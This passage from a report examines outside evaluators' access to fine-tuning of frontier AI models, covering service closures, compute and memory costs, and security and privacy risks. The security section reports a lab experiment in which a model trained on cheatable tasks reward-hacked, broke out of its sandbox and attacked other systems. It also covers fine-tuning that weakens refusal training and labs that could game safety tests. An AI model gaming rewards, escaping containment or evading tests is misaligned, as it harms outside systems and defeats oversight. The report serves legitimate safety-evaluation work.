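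Even before the closure, OpenAI's fine-tuning service had fallen well behind the frontier. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the newest models the public could fine-tune were from April 2025. At fifteen months old, they were too old to be frontier models by Brundage and colleagues' definition. An evaluator with full access to the service could still study how fine-tuning works, but could no longer use it to test frontier models.

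### The reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI's public notices give no reason for the closure. The only explanation is second-hand, from an email to developers quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. In the email, OpenAI argued that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats. It said that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning.

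The quotation is probably accurate. Another customer posted part of the email in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, and the terms match the official timetable. That customer wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money, but offered no evidence. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for managing what coding agents are given to work with and could benefit if businesses stop training models and look for other ways to improve them. That is a reason for some caution about his broader claim that the industry is moving away from fine-tuning.

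OpenAI's reason plausibly explains falling demand. Many businesses fine-tuned models to get answers in a fixed format or a house style, and a model that follows instructions well can do that from a prompt. But evaluators wanted fine-tuning to find skills that prompting misses, so better instruction-following doesn't replace it for them. The quoted email doesn't mention safety testing, and OpenAI may not have considered it when deciding what to do with a commercial product.

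Falling demand also can't be the full explanation, since dozens of companies had been tuning GPT-5 a few months earlier. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI systems. Voss thinks customers have split into two groups: a few companies with their own machine-learning teams train models more than ever, while everyone else works on prompts and tools. If Voss is right, a lab has good commercial reasons to drop the self-serve product and deal with the few heavy users directly. OpenAI could still do this, because its notice covers only self-serve tuning.

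### GPT-5 through Microsoft

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, where it has been expanding fine-tuning. In April 2026 it made o4-mini training available in more than a dozen regions at lower prices. In May, the same month that OpenAI began its closure, Microsoft (2026) announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 had reached "gated GA". GA, or general availability, means that a product has left its trial stage, though access may still be restricted. Microsoft's guide to the service, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes access to GPT-5 as "by invitation only" and directs interested customers to their Microsoft account team.

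GPT-5 was more than nine months old by then, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5. Still, GPT-5 is the most capable OpenAI model that outsiders are known to have been able to fine-tune.

This fine-tuning service has limits that matter for dangerous-capability tests. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists supervised fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5. An invited evaluator therefore couldn't use supervised fine-tuning on GPT-5, the same limit OpenAI's customers had with o4-mini, a weaker model.

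Microsoft also restricts the graders. A customer can compare the model's answer with a known one, or have another model (GPT-4o or o3-mini) or a short program score it. The program has no network access and must finish within two minutes, so it could check whether the model had found the right string of text in a capture-the-flag challenge, but not whether the model's exploit worked against a live test network. Microsoft has a private trial of graders that run on the customer's own machines, which might solve this. Training jobs pause automatically when they have cost $5,000, but the customer can resume them, so the pause protects against surprise bills more than it limits the research.

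### Claude and Gemini

Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI. In both cases, the cloud company runs the training.

These offers show that OpenAI's closure is not industry-wide. They show little about timing, because Sawers names neither the models nor the dates on which tuning opened. If customers can tune only a small or old Claude model, evaluators learn little about the newest one, just as they would have learned little about o3 from tuning GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's record is a reason not to assume that these offers include the strongest models.

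### How far "only during deployment" holds

Customers of public fine-tuning services can't train a model before the lab releases it, and they may have to wait longer or never get access. At OpenAI, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were tunable on the day of release. Three more small models became tunable within a month of release, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o took between three and six months. The public could not fine-tune o3 or any model from GPT-5 onwards, even during deployment.

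Labs can fine-tune their own models before release. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and hacking before OpenAI published it. GPT-4.1 is a more informative case because it involved the fine-tuning service that customers use. OpenAI must have been able to run customer-style training jobs on GPT-4.1 before anyone outside could use the model, unless it connected the model to that service within a single day. An evaluator could in principle have submitted a job during that period before release. It is not public whether the service was ready days or weeks ahead, and a few days would have been too short for most evaluations.

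OpenAI also continues to make specialised versions of its newest models. It released GPT-5.1-Codex, a version of GPT-5.1 optimised for programming, on the same day as GPT-5.1. In August 2026, a month after GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI offered approved security professionals GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it had trained for tasks such as testing whether a software flaw can be exploited. A current model with extra training in hacking is close to what an evaluator would want to build. But OpenAI chose the training data and the objective, so an evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Cyber would be measuring how capable OpenAI's own training had made the model.

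## What must a lab build and pay for before an outsider can fine-tune a model?

An evaluator who wants to train a model on its own data, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Cyber, needs the lab to run a fine-tuning service. Several companies sell such a service for open-weight models, and Microsoft sells and documents one for OpenAI's models. Labs publish much less about the systems they use on unreleased models, so the claims below about those systems are inferences from the public services and from how large models work in general.

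### From an uploaded file to a tuned model

When the evaluator from the earlier example uploads its 170 worked solutions to hacking challenges, the service first checks that it can read the file and that each example follows the expected format and fits within the length of text the model can handle. The service may also screen the content for misuse. It then splits the text into tokens and adds the markers that the lab used in its own post-training to separate the user's words from the model's.

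A mistake with those markers can spoil a result. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) gives an example from HELM, a set of standard tests that a Stanford team ran on many companies' models. Anthropic had trained Claude on conversations that marked each speaker in a particular way. The Stanford team left these markers out so that it could prompt every model the same way, and Anthropic thought Claude's scores were misleading as a result. A fine-tuning service with the wrong markers would train the model on conversations formatted differently from those used in testing, and an outsider who didn't know the lab's format would struggle to spot the error.

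Once the data is ready, a scheduler has to find the hardware. Fine-tuning a large model takes dozens or hundreds of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI, all free at the same time and connected by a fast network. The lab can reserve some for evaluators or make their jobs wait. *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025* (Frame, 2025) describes a cheaper option from Microsoft, which charges customers half price for training if they let it interrupt their jobs when it needs the chips. Customers can run up to ten of these jobs at once. This would suit an evaluator comparing many settings, but not one with only a week left before a model's release.

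The service then loads the model. A very large model's weights don't fit on a single GPU, so the software splits them across several, which exchange partial results as they work. If one GPU fails, the whole job stops. The service therefore saves its progress regularly so it can resume after replacing the broken machine.

The training software works backwards through the model's layers to find the gradients. It should also save several checkpoints during training, because more training isn't always better. *You probably don’t want to fine-tune* (Couch, 2026) describes how a model can gain one ability while losing too much of its general intelligence, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An evaluator who finds this can go back to an earlier checkpoint.

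Finally, the service stores the tuned weights, records which version of the original model they came from, and makes them available to that evaluator alone. The evaluator also needs the original model, running with the same tools and output limits. Otherwise, the before-and-after comparison will mix the effects of training with those of the setup.

### Why serving software can't simply train

A lab has to be able to serve a new model before anyone, even its own staff, can test it. But serving software and training software do different things with the same weights.

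A serving program produces an answer one token at a time. It keeps a cache of intermediate results for the conversation and discards nearly everything else. Engineers reduce its cost by processing many users' requests together and often by storing the weights at lower precision. A training program already has the full example, so it can process all the tokens at once. But it must keep the activations from every layer until it has worked backwards through them, and it needs memory for the gradients. It also needs higher precision, because each update is so small that rounding could erase it.

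The two programs may also split the weights across GPUs differently, so the lab has to convert a tuned model before serving it. Small differences in the calculations can then make the served model behave slightly differently than it did when measured in the training software.

If a new architecture changes how the layers process text, engineers have to write fast code to serve the new layers and more code to compute their gradients. The lab must already have training code, since it trained the model, but pre-training code runs one enormous job for weeks or months under specialists' supervision. A fine-tuning service runs many short jobs for people who can't see inside the system, and it has to keep each user's data separate. Labs may adapt their research code for the service or write new code, but they don't publish enough to show which.

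Many large models also have mixture-of-experts layers. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A model can therefore have a trillion parameters but use only a fraction of them at a time. To fine-tune such a model, engineers must decide whether to train the router and whether to give every expert its own adapter. If the training data is narrow, the router may send most tokens to a few experts, leaving some GPUs with too much work while others sit idle.

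Reinforcement fine-tuning runs the serving and training programs in a loop. The serving program generates attempts, a grader scores them, the training program updates the weights, and the service copies the new weights to the serving program for the next round. The service also has to run the outsider's grader without letting it interfere with anything else. Microsoft gives a customer's grader one processor core and 2 GB of memory, and the training job fails if the grader crashes too often.

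Microsoft (2026) warned customers in April that if a grader looks for an answer under the wrong label, the fine-tuning job may "fail silently or score incorrectly". Microsoft requires a separate validation set and tests the model on it at intervals during training, which helps customers see whether the model is improving. But a wrong grader would make the validation scores wrong too.

Hacking tests add another difficulty, because the model has to use tools while it trains. Frame described a private trial in which o4-mini and GPT-5 could call customers' own tools during their reasoning. Microsoft advises customers in such trials to prepare their tools for "training-scale traffic" and to plan for slow responses. If a model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 challenges and runs 30 commands per attempt, one pass produces 480,000 commands, and someone has to supply enough isolated practice machines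 to run them.

### How much memory a trillion-parameter model needs

The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, so this example uses a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, 100 billion of which are active for each token. It assumes the lab's GPUs have 80 GB of memory each.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A common way to do it uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter:

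- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each update

Fully fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model takes 16 TB of memory, which would fill 200 GPUs before the software had stored any activations. Each fully tuned version then takes up 2 TB of storage, at 2 bytes per parameter.

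An adapter avoids most of this. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product acts as a correction:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Suppose $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67.1 million parameters. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they have

$$16 \times (8{,}192 + 8{,}192) = 262{,}144$$

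parameters, which is 0.39% of the number in $W$. If the same share held across the whole model, the adapter would have 3.9 billion parameters and take up about 8 GB. (The share is larger for smaller matrices, such as those in many experts, so a real adapter might be several times that size.)

| What the GPUs must hold | Memory | 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, before activations | 16 TB | 200 |
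| Adapter training, before activations | 2.06 TB | 26 |
| One full copy for serving | 2 TB | 25 |
| One more adapter beside a shared copy | 0.008 TB | a tenth of one |

Adapter training still needs the whole original model in memory, because the adapter works only as a correction to that model. It saves memory by keeping the gradients, precise copies and running averages only for the adapter.

Experience with large open models suggests that full fine-tuning is hard even for specialists. Shisa, a Japanese AI company, fully fine-tuned Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which would need about 6.5 TB by the same calculation. In a report quoted on Willison's blog, Shisa called the training "extremely difficult" and said it knew of only three other groups that had published a full fine-tune of that model.

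Adapters also make serving cheaper, because dozens of evaluators and customers could share one loaded copy of the model. For an input $x$, the tuned layer computes $Wx + B(Ax)$. $W$ is the same for every user, so the serving program can calculate $Wx$ for many users together and then add each user's own small correction, $B(Ax)$.

This works only if the serving program supports adapters. If it doesn't, engineers can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently and serve the result as an ordinary model, but that produces another full 2 TB copy, so serving could be expensive even if training the adapter was cheap.

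### How much computing the training takes

The computing cost of training is much less of an obstacle. A usual estimate is six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each training token, two for running the model forwards and four for working backwards. Suppose the evaluator has 3,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each and goes through them four times, which makes 60 million training tokens. The number of operations is then

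$$C \approx 6 \times (10^{11}) \times (6 \times 10^{7}) = 3.6 \times 10^{19}.$$

A GPU that completes $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a plausible rate for a data-centre chip from 2023, would take 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours, to finish the run. In practice 200 GPUs would share the work and finish in under eight minutes, plus time to load the model and exchange results. At an assumed price of \$3 per GPU-hour, the run costs \$75. An adapter would save about a third of the arithmetic, because the software doesn't have to compute gradients for the frozen weights.

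Reinforcement fine-tuning costs more because the model has to write its own attempts. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt. Training on those 320 million tokens takes about 130 GPU-hours. Writing them takes fewer operations, but GPUs are inefficient when producing one token at a time. If they perform operations at a tenth of the training rate, the writing takes about 440 GPU-hours. One pass through the problems would cost around \$1,700, and an evaluator might want ten passes, for a total of about \$17,000. That could strain a small non-profit, but it's a tiny expense for a company that trains frontier models.

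Serving a full copy can cost far more than training it. The model alone needs 25 GPUs, so suppose the lab uses four machines with eight GPUs each. Reserving them for one evaluator for two weeks takes 10,752 GPU-hours, about 430 times as many as the supervised training run, and costs roughly \$32,000. Serving five full tuned copies at once for comparison would cost five times as much.

The lab could reduce this bill by loading a version only when the evaluator is ready to test it. Reading 2 TB from storage at 10 GB a second takes a little over three minutes. Keeping the model loaded for one day uses 768 GPU-hours, which cost about \$2,300. Serving is therefore expensive mainly when the lab has no adapter support and keeps full copies loaded while nobody is using them.

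### The argument on a forum in 2024

These figures help settle parts of an argument from 2024. *Questions for labs* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) lists questions that Stein-Perlman sent to AI companies in connection with AI Lab Watch, his website scoring their safety practices. Anthropic had suggested that sharing models before deployment was a hard engineering problem. Stein-Perlman understood why labs might worry about leaks but not why the engineering would be hard, and he proposed that they "just share API access early, with fine-tuning". The labs gave almost no answers, so commenters tried to work out what the difficulty might be.

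One commenter argued that fine-tuning access could be "extremely expensive if implemented naively", because labs might not have cheap adapter training ready for new models, even for their own staff. When asked whether the expense would be engineers' time or computing, the commenter said it would be the computing needed to run the tuned models if LoRA wasn't set up properly. The arithmetic supports this explanation of where the expense would arise. But \$32,000 for two weeks isn't a large sum for a frontier lab, even multiplied by several versions and evaluators, so the arithmetic doesn't support the commenter's further claim that the costs "could be vast".

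Another commenter doubted that computing for training was a serious cost, since a capability evaluation often needs only a few thousand examples. At \$75 a run, that seems right. A further comment guessed that fine-tuning without LoRA would be "only ~10x more expensive" than running the model forwards. It takes three times as many arithmetic operations per token. It also needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter instead of 2, so a lab needs eight times as many GPUs to hold everything, which is close to the guess.

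The same comment suggested that the next pre-training run might have taken all the hardware. If every GPU is busy, giving 200 of them to an evaluator delays other work, and the lab may care more about that delay than about the price per GPU-hour. Still, Microsoft's half-price service shows that a company can fit training jobs into spare capacity, and labs probably sometimes have gaps long enough for a job that needs less than an hour of computing.

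The commenters disagreed most about engineering. One thought that labs must already have the necessary systems because they ran so many internal fine-tuning experiments for safety research, but said that offering the tuned models through an API might take a lot of extra work. The commenter who had warned about serving costs replied that labs perhaps did little fine-tuning internally. Wallace and colleagues' safety study of gpt-oss weakens that reply, at least for OpenAI, because it involved internal fine-tuning.

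The extra work of turning internal software into a service for outsiders is probably the largest real obstacle the commenters discussed, but no lab has said how many engineers it takes or how long. Another comment suggested that custom fine-tuning might be hard to set up and that labs "often only set it up during deployment". OpenAI's release dates are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with OpenAI being able to set it up earlier and seeing no reason to.

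### The cost in staff time

Anthropic's clearest public account of what a lab must provide for outside testing is about staff rather than hardware. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, tested Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves or acquiring resources. Anthropic had expected the collaboration to be straightforward, but found that it needed "significant science and engineering support" and that full-time help for the evaluators took resources away from its own evaluations.

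Anthropic doesn't give the number of staff or hours, and doesn't attribute the work to fine-tuning. It says that getting a model to perform near its limits is a difficult research problem, and that most expertise in prompting and fine-tuning is inside AI companies. After reading the evaluators' final report, its staff realised they could have helped more if they had known the details of the method earlier.

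For the HELM tests, Anthropic gave the Stanford team API access and reported that this required no significant engineering on its side, though the wrong prompt format affected the results. The deeper test needed much more support. Fine-tuning would probably need even more, since evaluators would want advice on settings and an explanation whenever a training run failed. Better documentation could reduce that work, but not eliminate it when the model is new and the lab's own staff are still learning how it behaves.

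Stein-Perlman also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Clark co-wrote Anthropic's 2023 account, so he may have had that experience in mind. He may also have meant organisational difficulties, such as agreeing on contracts or fitting tests into a release schedule. His remark is about testing in general, so it is weak evidence that fine-tuning is technically hard.

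Staff time can easily cost more than the training. If an engineer costs the lab \$500,000 a year, a week of their work costs about \$9,600, as much as 128 of the supervised training runs above. Spending more can't always make the right staff available, because the few people who understand a new model best are also the ones finishing it in the last weeks before release.

### Why the pieces come together at launch

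The costs may give a lab that builds a fine-tuning service a reason to open it at launch or soon afterwards. This is an inference, since labs haven't explained their schedules in terms of cost.

The lab may still be changing the model until shortly before release. An adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights. It will usually load on a later checkpoint, because the matrices are still the right size, but it may work less well. An evaluator who tuned an early checkpoint would have to repeat the training on the final model or argue that the difference was too small to matter. The lab's engineers would also have to adjust the fine-tuning service whenever they changed the architecture or the format of conversations.

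Serving a fine-tuned model is also easier after launch. Before release, the lab may run the model on a modest number of machines for its staff and testers. Afterwards, it runs many copies for customers, and one more adapter adds little to the load. Serving could be as easy before release if the lab already ran the model widely for internal use and its serving software supported adapters.

Customers also help to pay for the engineering. Suppose the service takes one engineer-year to build for a new model, at the \$500,000 assumed above. The cost per user is about \$167,000 if only three outside evaluators use it, but \$100 if 5,000 business customers do. A lab with that many customers would build the service anyway and can let evaluators use it too. This makes OpenAI's decision to close self-serve fine-tuning more important for evaluators, because a lab that no longer sells self-serve fine-tuning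 has to justify the whole cost as safety work or as a service to a few large customers.

The same-day fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1 suggests that fine-tuning before launch is still possible. An evaluator can also learn something useful from weights that aren't final, particularly if the lab expects only minor changes. Labs may wait until launch to open fine-tuning because of convenience and commercial demand, even if they could open it earlier.

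### What Tinker shows about shared services

Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service for open-weight models, is good evidence that the shared design works. Thinking Machines runs the training on its own clusters, schedules the jobs, allocates hardware, and handles failures. It uses LoRA so that many customers' training runs can share the same pool of compute.

Tinker's customers write the training procedure on their own computers and call a few basic functions that run on Tinker's machines. One function runs a batch forwards and backwards through the model to compute gradients, and another generates text from the current model. These are enough for supervised training, and for reinforcement training if the customer adds a way to score the text. According to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, customers can also write their own loss function, while Tinker decides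 how to split the model and data among machines. Charnock and colleagues classify custom loss functions as white-box access, but Tinker's customers can use them without managing the hardware.

Tinker also works at a scale close to that of the invented example. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Customers could fine-tune it on Tinker the day it came out, as Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). By the same formula, training it on 60 million tokens would take only about 10 GPU-hours.

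An adapter might reveal less of a model's ability than full fine-tuning would. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that models trained with LoRA often give lower-quality output, but also that Thinking Machines claimed its version could match standard fine-tuning. The company made its case in *LoRA Without Regret*. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, summarised the finding as LoRA being just as good as full fine-tuning so long as the dataset is small and the job isn't pre-training. LoRA also worked very well for reinforcement learning, where each attempt may earn only a single score, so the adapter has little new information to hold.

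If that holds for frontier models, adapters are probably enough for most attempts to draw out an existing skill. In earlier experiments, hidden skills usually came back after training on one to a few hundred examples. An adapter might fall short if an evaluator wanted to teach a model a large new body of knowledge, as OpenAI did with legal material for Harvey, but few outside evaluators could assemble enough specialised data for that.

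Tinker is less informative about how easily a closed lab could do the same. Thinking Machines planned Inkling from the start as a model for customers to fine-tune, and acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison that it was "not the strongest overall model available today". A lab whose main product is a chatbot or coding assistant that customers don't fine-tune might build its serving system for speed alone and later find it hard to add adapters. Its model might also have unusual layers that existing fine-tuning software can't handle.

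These differences could add months of engineering at one lab and very little at another, and outsiders can't check. But Tinker makes it hard to argue that a model is too large for outsiders to fine-tune, or that every evaluator would need a separate copy. Inkling and GPT-4.1 also show that a company can have such a service ready by launch day. Thinking Machines does have one advantage that a closed lab couldn't get through engineering. Anyone can download Inkling's weights, so the company doesn't need to stop customers from using the service to steal them.

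## What security and misuse risks does fine-tuning access create?

A closed lab has to guard against theft and against misuse of a model that someone has trained to be dangerous. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out to map these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. The study, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, had support from Google and drew on the views of 39 experts from labs, evaluators and elsewhere. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, and a dash means they gave no rating.

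| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals, including fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding it from knowledge of its design | Low | Medium | – |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High |
| Bypassing its safety controls | High | Medium | High |
| Use in a real attack | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
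| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its purpose | Medium | – | High |

Hurel and colleagues concluded that the last column carries the most risk overall, but the access it covers ranges from uploading a file of examples to editing weights directly and removing safety controls. Tampering matters most when the altered model reaches other users, and an adapter that only the evaluator can query leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. For theft, they rated fine-tuning no higher than ordinary querying, which a competitor can already use to train an imitation on the model's answers. They describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. None of the incidents they recount involved an evaluator abusing fine-tuning access.

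### A more dangerous model in outside hands

Fine-tuning can weaken the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. An evaluator testing for hacking skills also uses fine-tuning to try to make the model better at hacking. A malicious evaluator, or a thief with an evaluator's password, could then use the fine-tuned model in an attack.

Labs already accept much of this risk. Anthropic lets outside evaluators test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and OpenAI gives vetted security researchers more permissive models. Fine-tuning adds only the risk from what a tuned model can do that those models can't. For hacking, that difference was small in gpt-oss. It could be large for a model with a hidden skill, but that is also when the lab has the most to gain from finding the skill before release. The lab can also limit who uses the tuned model and how often, and delete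 it after the test.

A tuned model might also do harm that nobody asked for. Reinforcement fine-tuning rewards whatever raises the score, including cheating if the task has a flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree.

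An evaluator could cause something similar by accidentally using a grader the model can fool or a hacking challenge with no legitimate solution. Anthropic found problems in over 10% of the tasks in its production training, so a small organisation building tasks in a hurry would probably produce some flawed ones too. The effect should be weaker in a short run on mostly sound tasks, since Anthropic chose all 80 of its tasks for their flaws.

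### Theft of unreleased weights

Before release, a lab can keep a model's weights on relatively few machines. A fine-tuning service may have to load them onto additional training and serving systems that also handle outsiders' files. Each extra system is another place where a thief could break in or an employee could make a mistake.

In the best-known leak from a research-access programme, Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. By contrast, an evaluator who uses a fine-tuning API never receives the weights and so can't leak them. Even a stolen adapter is of little use without the original weights it modifies.

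Labs can also slow a thief who gets inside. Tlaie and Farrell suggest isolating the network and limiting its bandwidth. At 10 megabits per second, copying the 2 TB of weights in the earlier trillion-parameter example would take about 18 days, which gives the lab time to notice the theft.

The danger depends partly on whether the evaluator supplies data or code. A file of examples can't copy the model's weights by itself if the software that reads it is secure. A custom loss function is a program, and a malicious one running beside the weights could try to send them out. The lab could avoid this by having evaluators run the function on their own computers, as Tinker's customers do with their training procedures. But the evaluators would then need the model's token probabilities, which can reveal details of its design.

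### What outputs reveal about a model's design

The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of $d$ numbers, $h$, into a score for each token in its vocabulary:

$$z = Wh.$$

The model's width, $d$, is usually much smaller than its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 tokens or more. At most $d$ lists of scores can be linearly independent, no matter how many an outsider collects. Researchers have used this limit to work out $d$, which labs often keep secret.

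*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests that contracts between labs and evaluators could plausibly deal with this risk, and that labs might be able to detect the systematic querying such an attack requires.

A lab can fine-tune a model on custom data without revealing these scores. The service can return the tuned model's answers and a few figures about the training, such as the average loss, which reveals far less than the scores because it combines thousands of tokens into one number. Gradients and activations are more sensitive, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can see them might recover some of the model's parameters. That risk justifies caution about white-box access, but it is a weak reason to refuse to train on an evaluator's examples.

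Evaluators who later work with a competitor could also bring design knowledge with them. For example, an evaluator who needs help with a failed training run may learn how the lab formats its data or chooses its settings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that labs were worried about this. One proposal under discussion would stop evaluators who work inside one lab from working at another at the same time. This might protect trade secrets, but it would also make the small number of experienced evaluators harder for labs to share.

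### Leaks of hazardous data and results

The evaluator's own files can be dangerous too. They might include worked solutions to hacking problems, sensitive biology questions, or notes on which data and settings raised a model's score the most. Someone could use those notes to train an open-weight model. Hurel and colleagues rated the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data and results, though they considered access to them one of the least risky types overall.

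Evaluators already hold sensitive questions for tests that involve no training, and with fine-tuning they also hold the answers and a record of what worked. Secure storage and agreed deletion dates reduce the risk. Hurel and colleagues suggest assessing an evaluator's security before granting access and requiring evaluators to tell the lab about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours. A government institute can probably meet such requirements more easily than a small non-profit.

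### Training data that a public service would reject

Public fine-tuning services commonly screen customers' training data for harmful content. This is sensible when access is open to the public, because a customer who uploads instructions for breaking into computers may intend to use the resulting model for crime. But an evaluator testing for hacking skills may need to upload the same kind of file, and a filter based only on the text can't distinguish the evaluator from the criminal.

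If the service rejects the file, the evaluator knows that the test has failed. It would be worse if the service removed the suspicious examples and trained on the rest. The evaluator might train on 170 worked solutions, lose the 60 most relevant ones without knowing it, and report a low score as evidence that the model was safe. A service that checks finished models for compliance with harmful requests would also block the models that evaluators want to build.

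Harmless data sometimes works in place of hazardous data, as it did when Che and colleagues recovered suppressed biology knowledge. But training on reasoning and coding problems did not bring out Oak's hidden hacking skill. An evaluator who avoids hazardous data therefore can't be confident that a low score reflects the model's real limit.

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no example answers because the model writes its own during training. But if the evaluator rewards correct answers to questions about dangerous biology, a successful run produces dangerous text, which output filters might block before the grader sees it.

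Charnock and colleagues list "unfiltered fine-tuning" as a form of grey-box access. To provide it, the lab has to exempt an evaluator from every filter that would interfere with the test, whether it applies to the uploaded data, the model's outputs during training, or the finished model. The lab also has to stop other customers from using the exemption. A commercial product may have no way to grant one, because its designers wanted the filters to apply to everyone. The lab could create a separate service for approved evaluators, but its staff would have to decide who qualifies and which data is too dangerous even for them.

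### Keeping the evaluator's tests secret

The evaluator also has reasons to distrust the lab. If the lab runs the training and the tuned model, it can read everything the evaluator sends. It could then train its next model on the evaluator's questions, either deliberately or by accidentally including the logs in a training set. The next model's score would rise even if it were no better at solving new problems.

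Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. They write $P_M$ and $P_E$ for what the model's owner and the evaluator each want to keep private, and $R_M$ and $R_E$ for what each requires from the other. The problem exists when

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing.$$

The evaluator wants access to a model whose workings the lab wants to keep secret. The lab wants assurance that the evaluator isn't misusing the model, and the easiest way to get it is to read the prompts and data that the evaluator wants to keep secret.

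A lab that knows the tests could also make a model look safer than it is. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and changed how the engine was controlled. They point out that a lab wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and still controls the model. They don't accuse AI companies of manipulating tests this way.

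Some evaluators have withheld material because of this risk. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private puzzles off the company's servers. Some labs promise certain customers that they won't retain their data, but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether evaluators receive this promise or whether anyone could verify that a lab keeps it.

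Fine-tuning can expose more of an evaluator's private material to the lab than querying does, because the evaluator may have to upload solutions and a grader as well as questions. The evaluator can limit this exposure by training on public material and saving its private problems for the final test. But that test would still run on the lab's servers, so the private problems would be as exposed as in an evaluation without fine-tuning.

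Labs have a reasonable argument for seeing an evaluator's tests. Anthropic thought it could have helped an early outside evaluation succeed if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the lab could give much of that help by telling the evaluator more about the model. The evaluator might still waste time rediscovering things the lab already knows, but Bucknall and colleagues think the extra independence may be worth it.

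### Which safeguards work

Keeping the weights on the lab's servers is the most thoroughly tested safeguard, because every fine-tuning API for a closed model does it. Labs can also log activity on those servers and set evaluators' accounts to expire automatically. These measures use ordinary security tools and should cost little once the service exists. But logging worsens the evaluator's privacy problem unless the lab records only who connected and when.

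Deleting a tuned model is also easy, but it stops anyone from repeating the test later. The lab could keep the original checkpoint and the evaluator could keep the data and settings, so they could retrain the model if someone questioned the result. Retraining would cost about \$75 in computing in the earlier supervised example, and no one would have to store a dangerous model for years.

Secure enclaves could protect both the lab's weights and the evaluator's data. An enclave is a part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. Each side would load its material, and the enclave would release only the agreed results. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, is among the groups working on this kind of technology.

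Researchers have shown that an enclave can run a private evaluation, but Bucknall and colleagues note that the demonstration covered only benchmark tests and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. According to Charnock and colleagues, all parties also had to be online at once. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising technical option but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Fine-tuning would be harder still, because training an adapter for the trillion-parameter example takes at least 26 GPUs, and the protection would have to cover all of them and the connections between them.

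An enclave would also prevent the lab from checking the evaluator's data for misuse. The two sides could agree on a filter to run inside it that reports only violations, but they would then have to trust the filter. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, would in theory make protected hardware unnecessary. Tlaie and Farrell say it is far from ready for modern language models.

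On-site work needs no new technology. Evaluators would use the lab's machines in a controlled room, perhaps with an escort, as auditors do in other industries. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this arrangement but call it "currently unfeasible", mainly because governments might resist inspections by foreign organisations. That objection doesn't apply when a lab invites an evaluator in. The main drawbacks are travel and the demands on the lab staff's time. On-site work also protects the lab better than the evaluator, since an escort may see the evaluator's tests.

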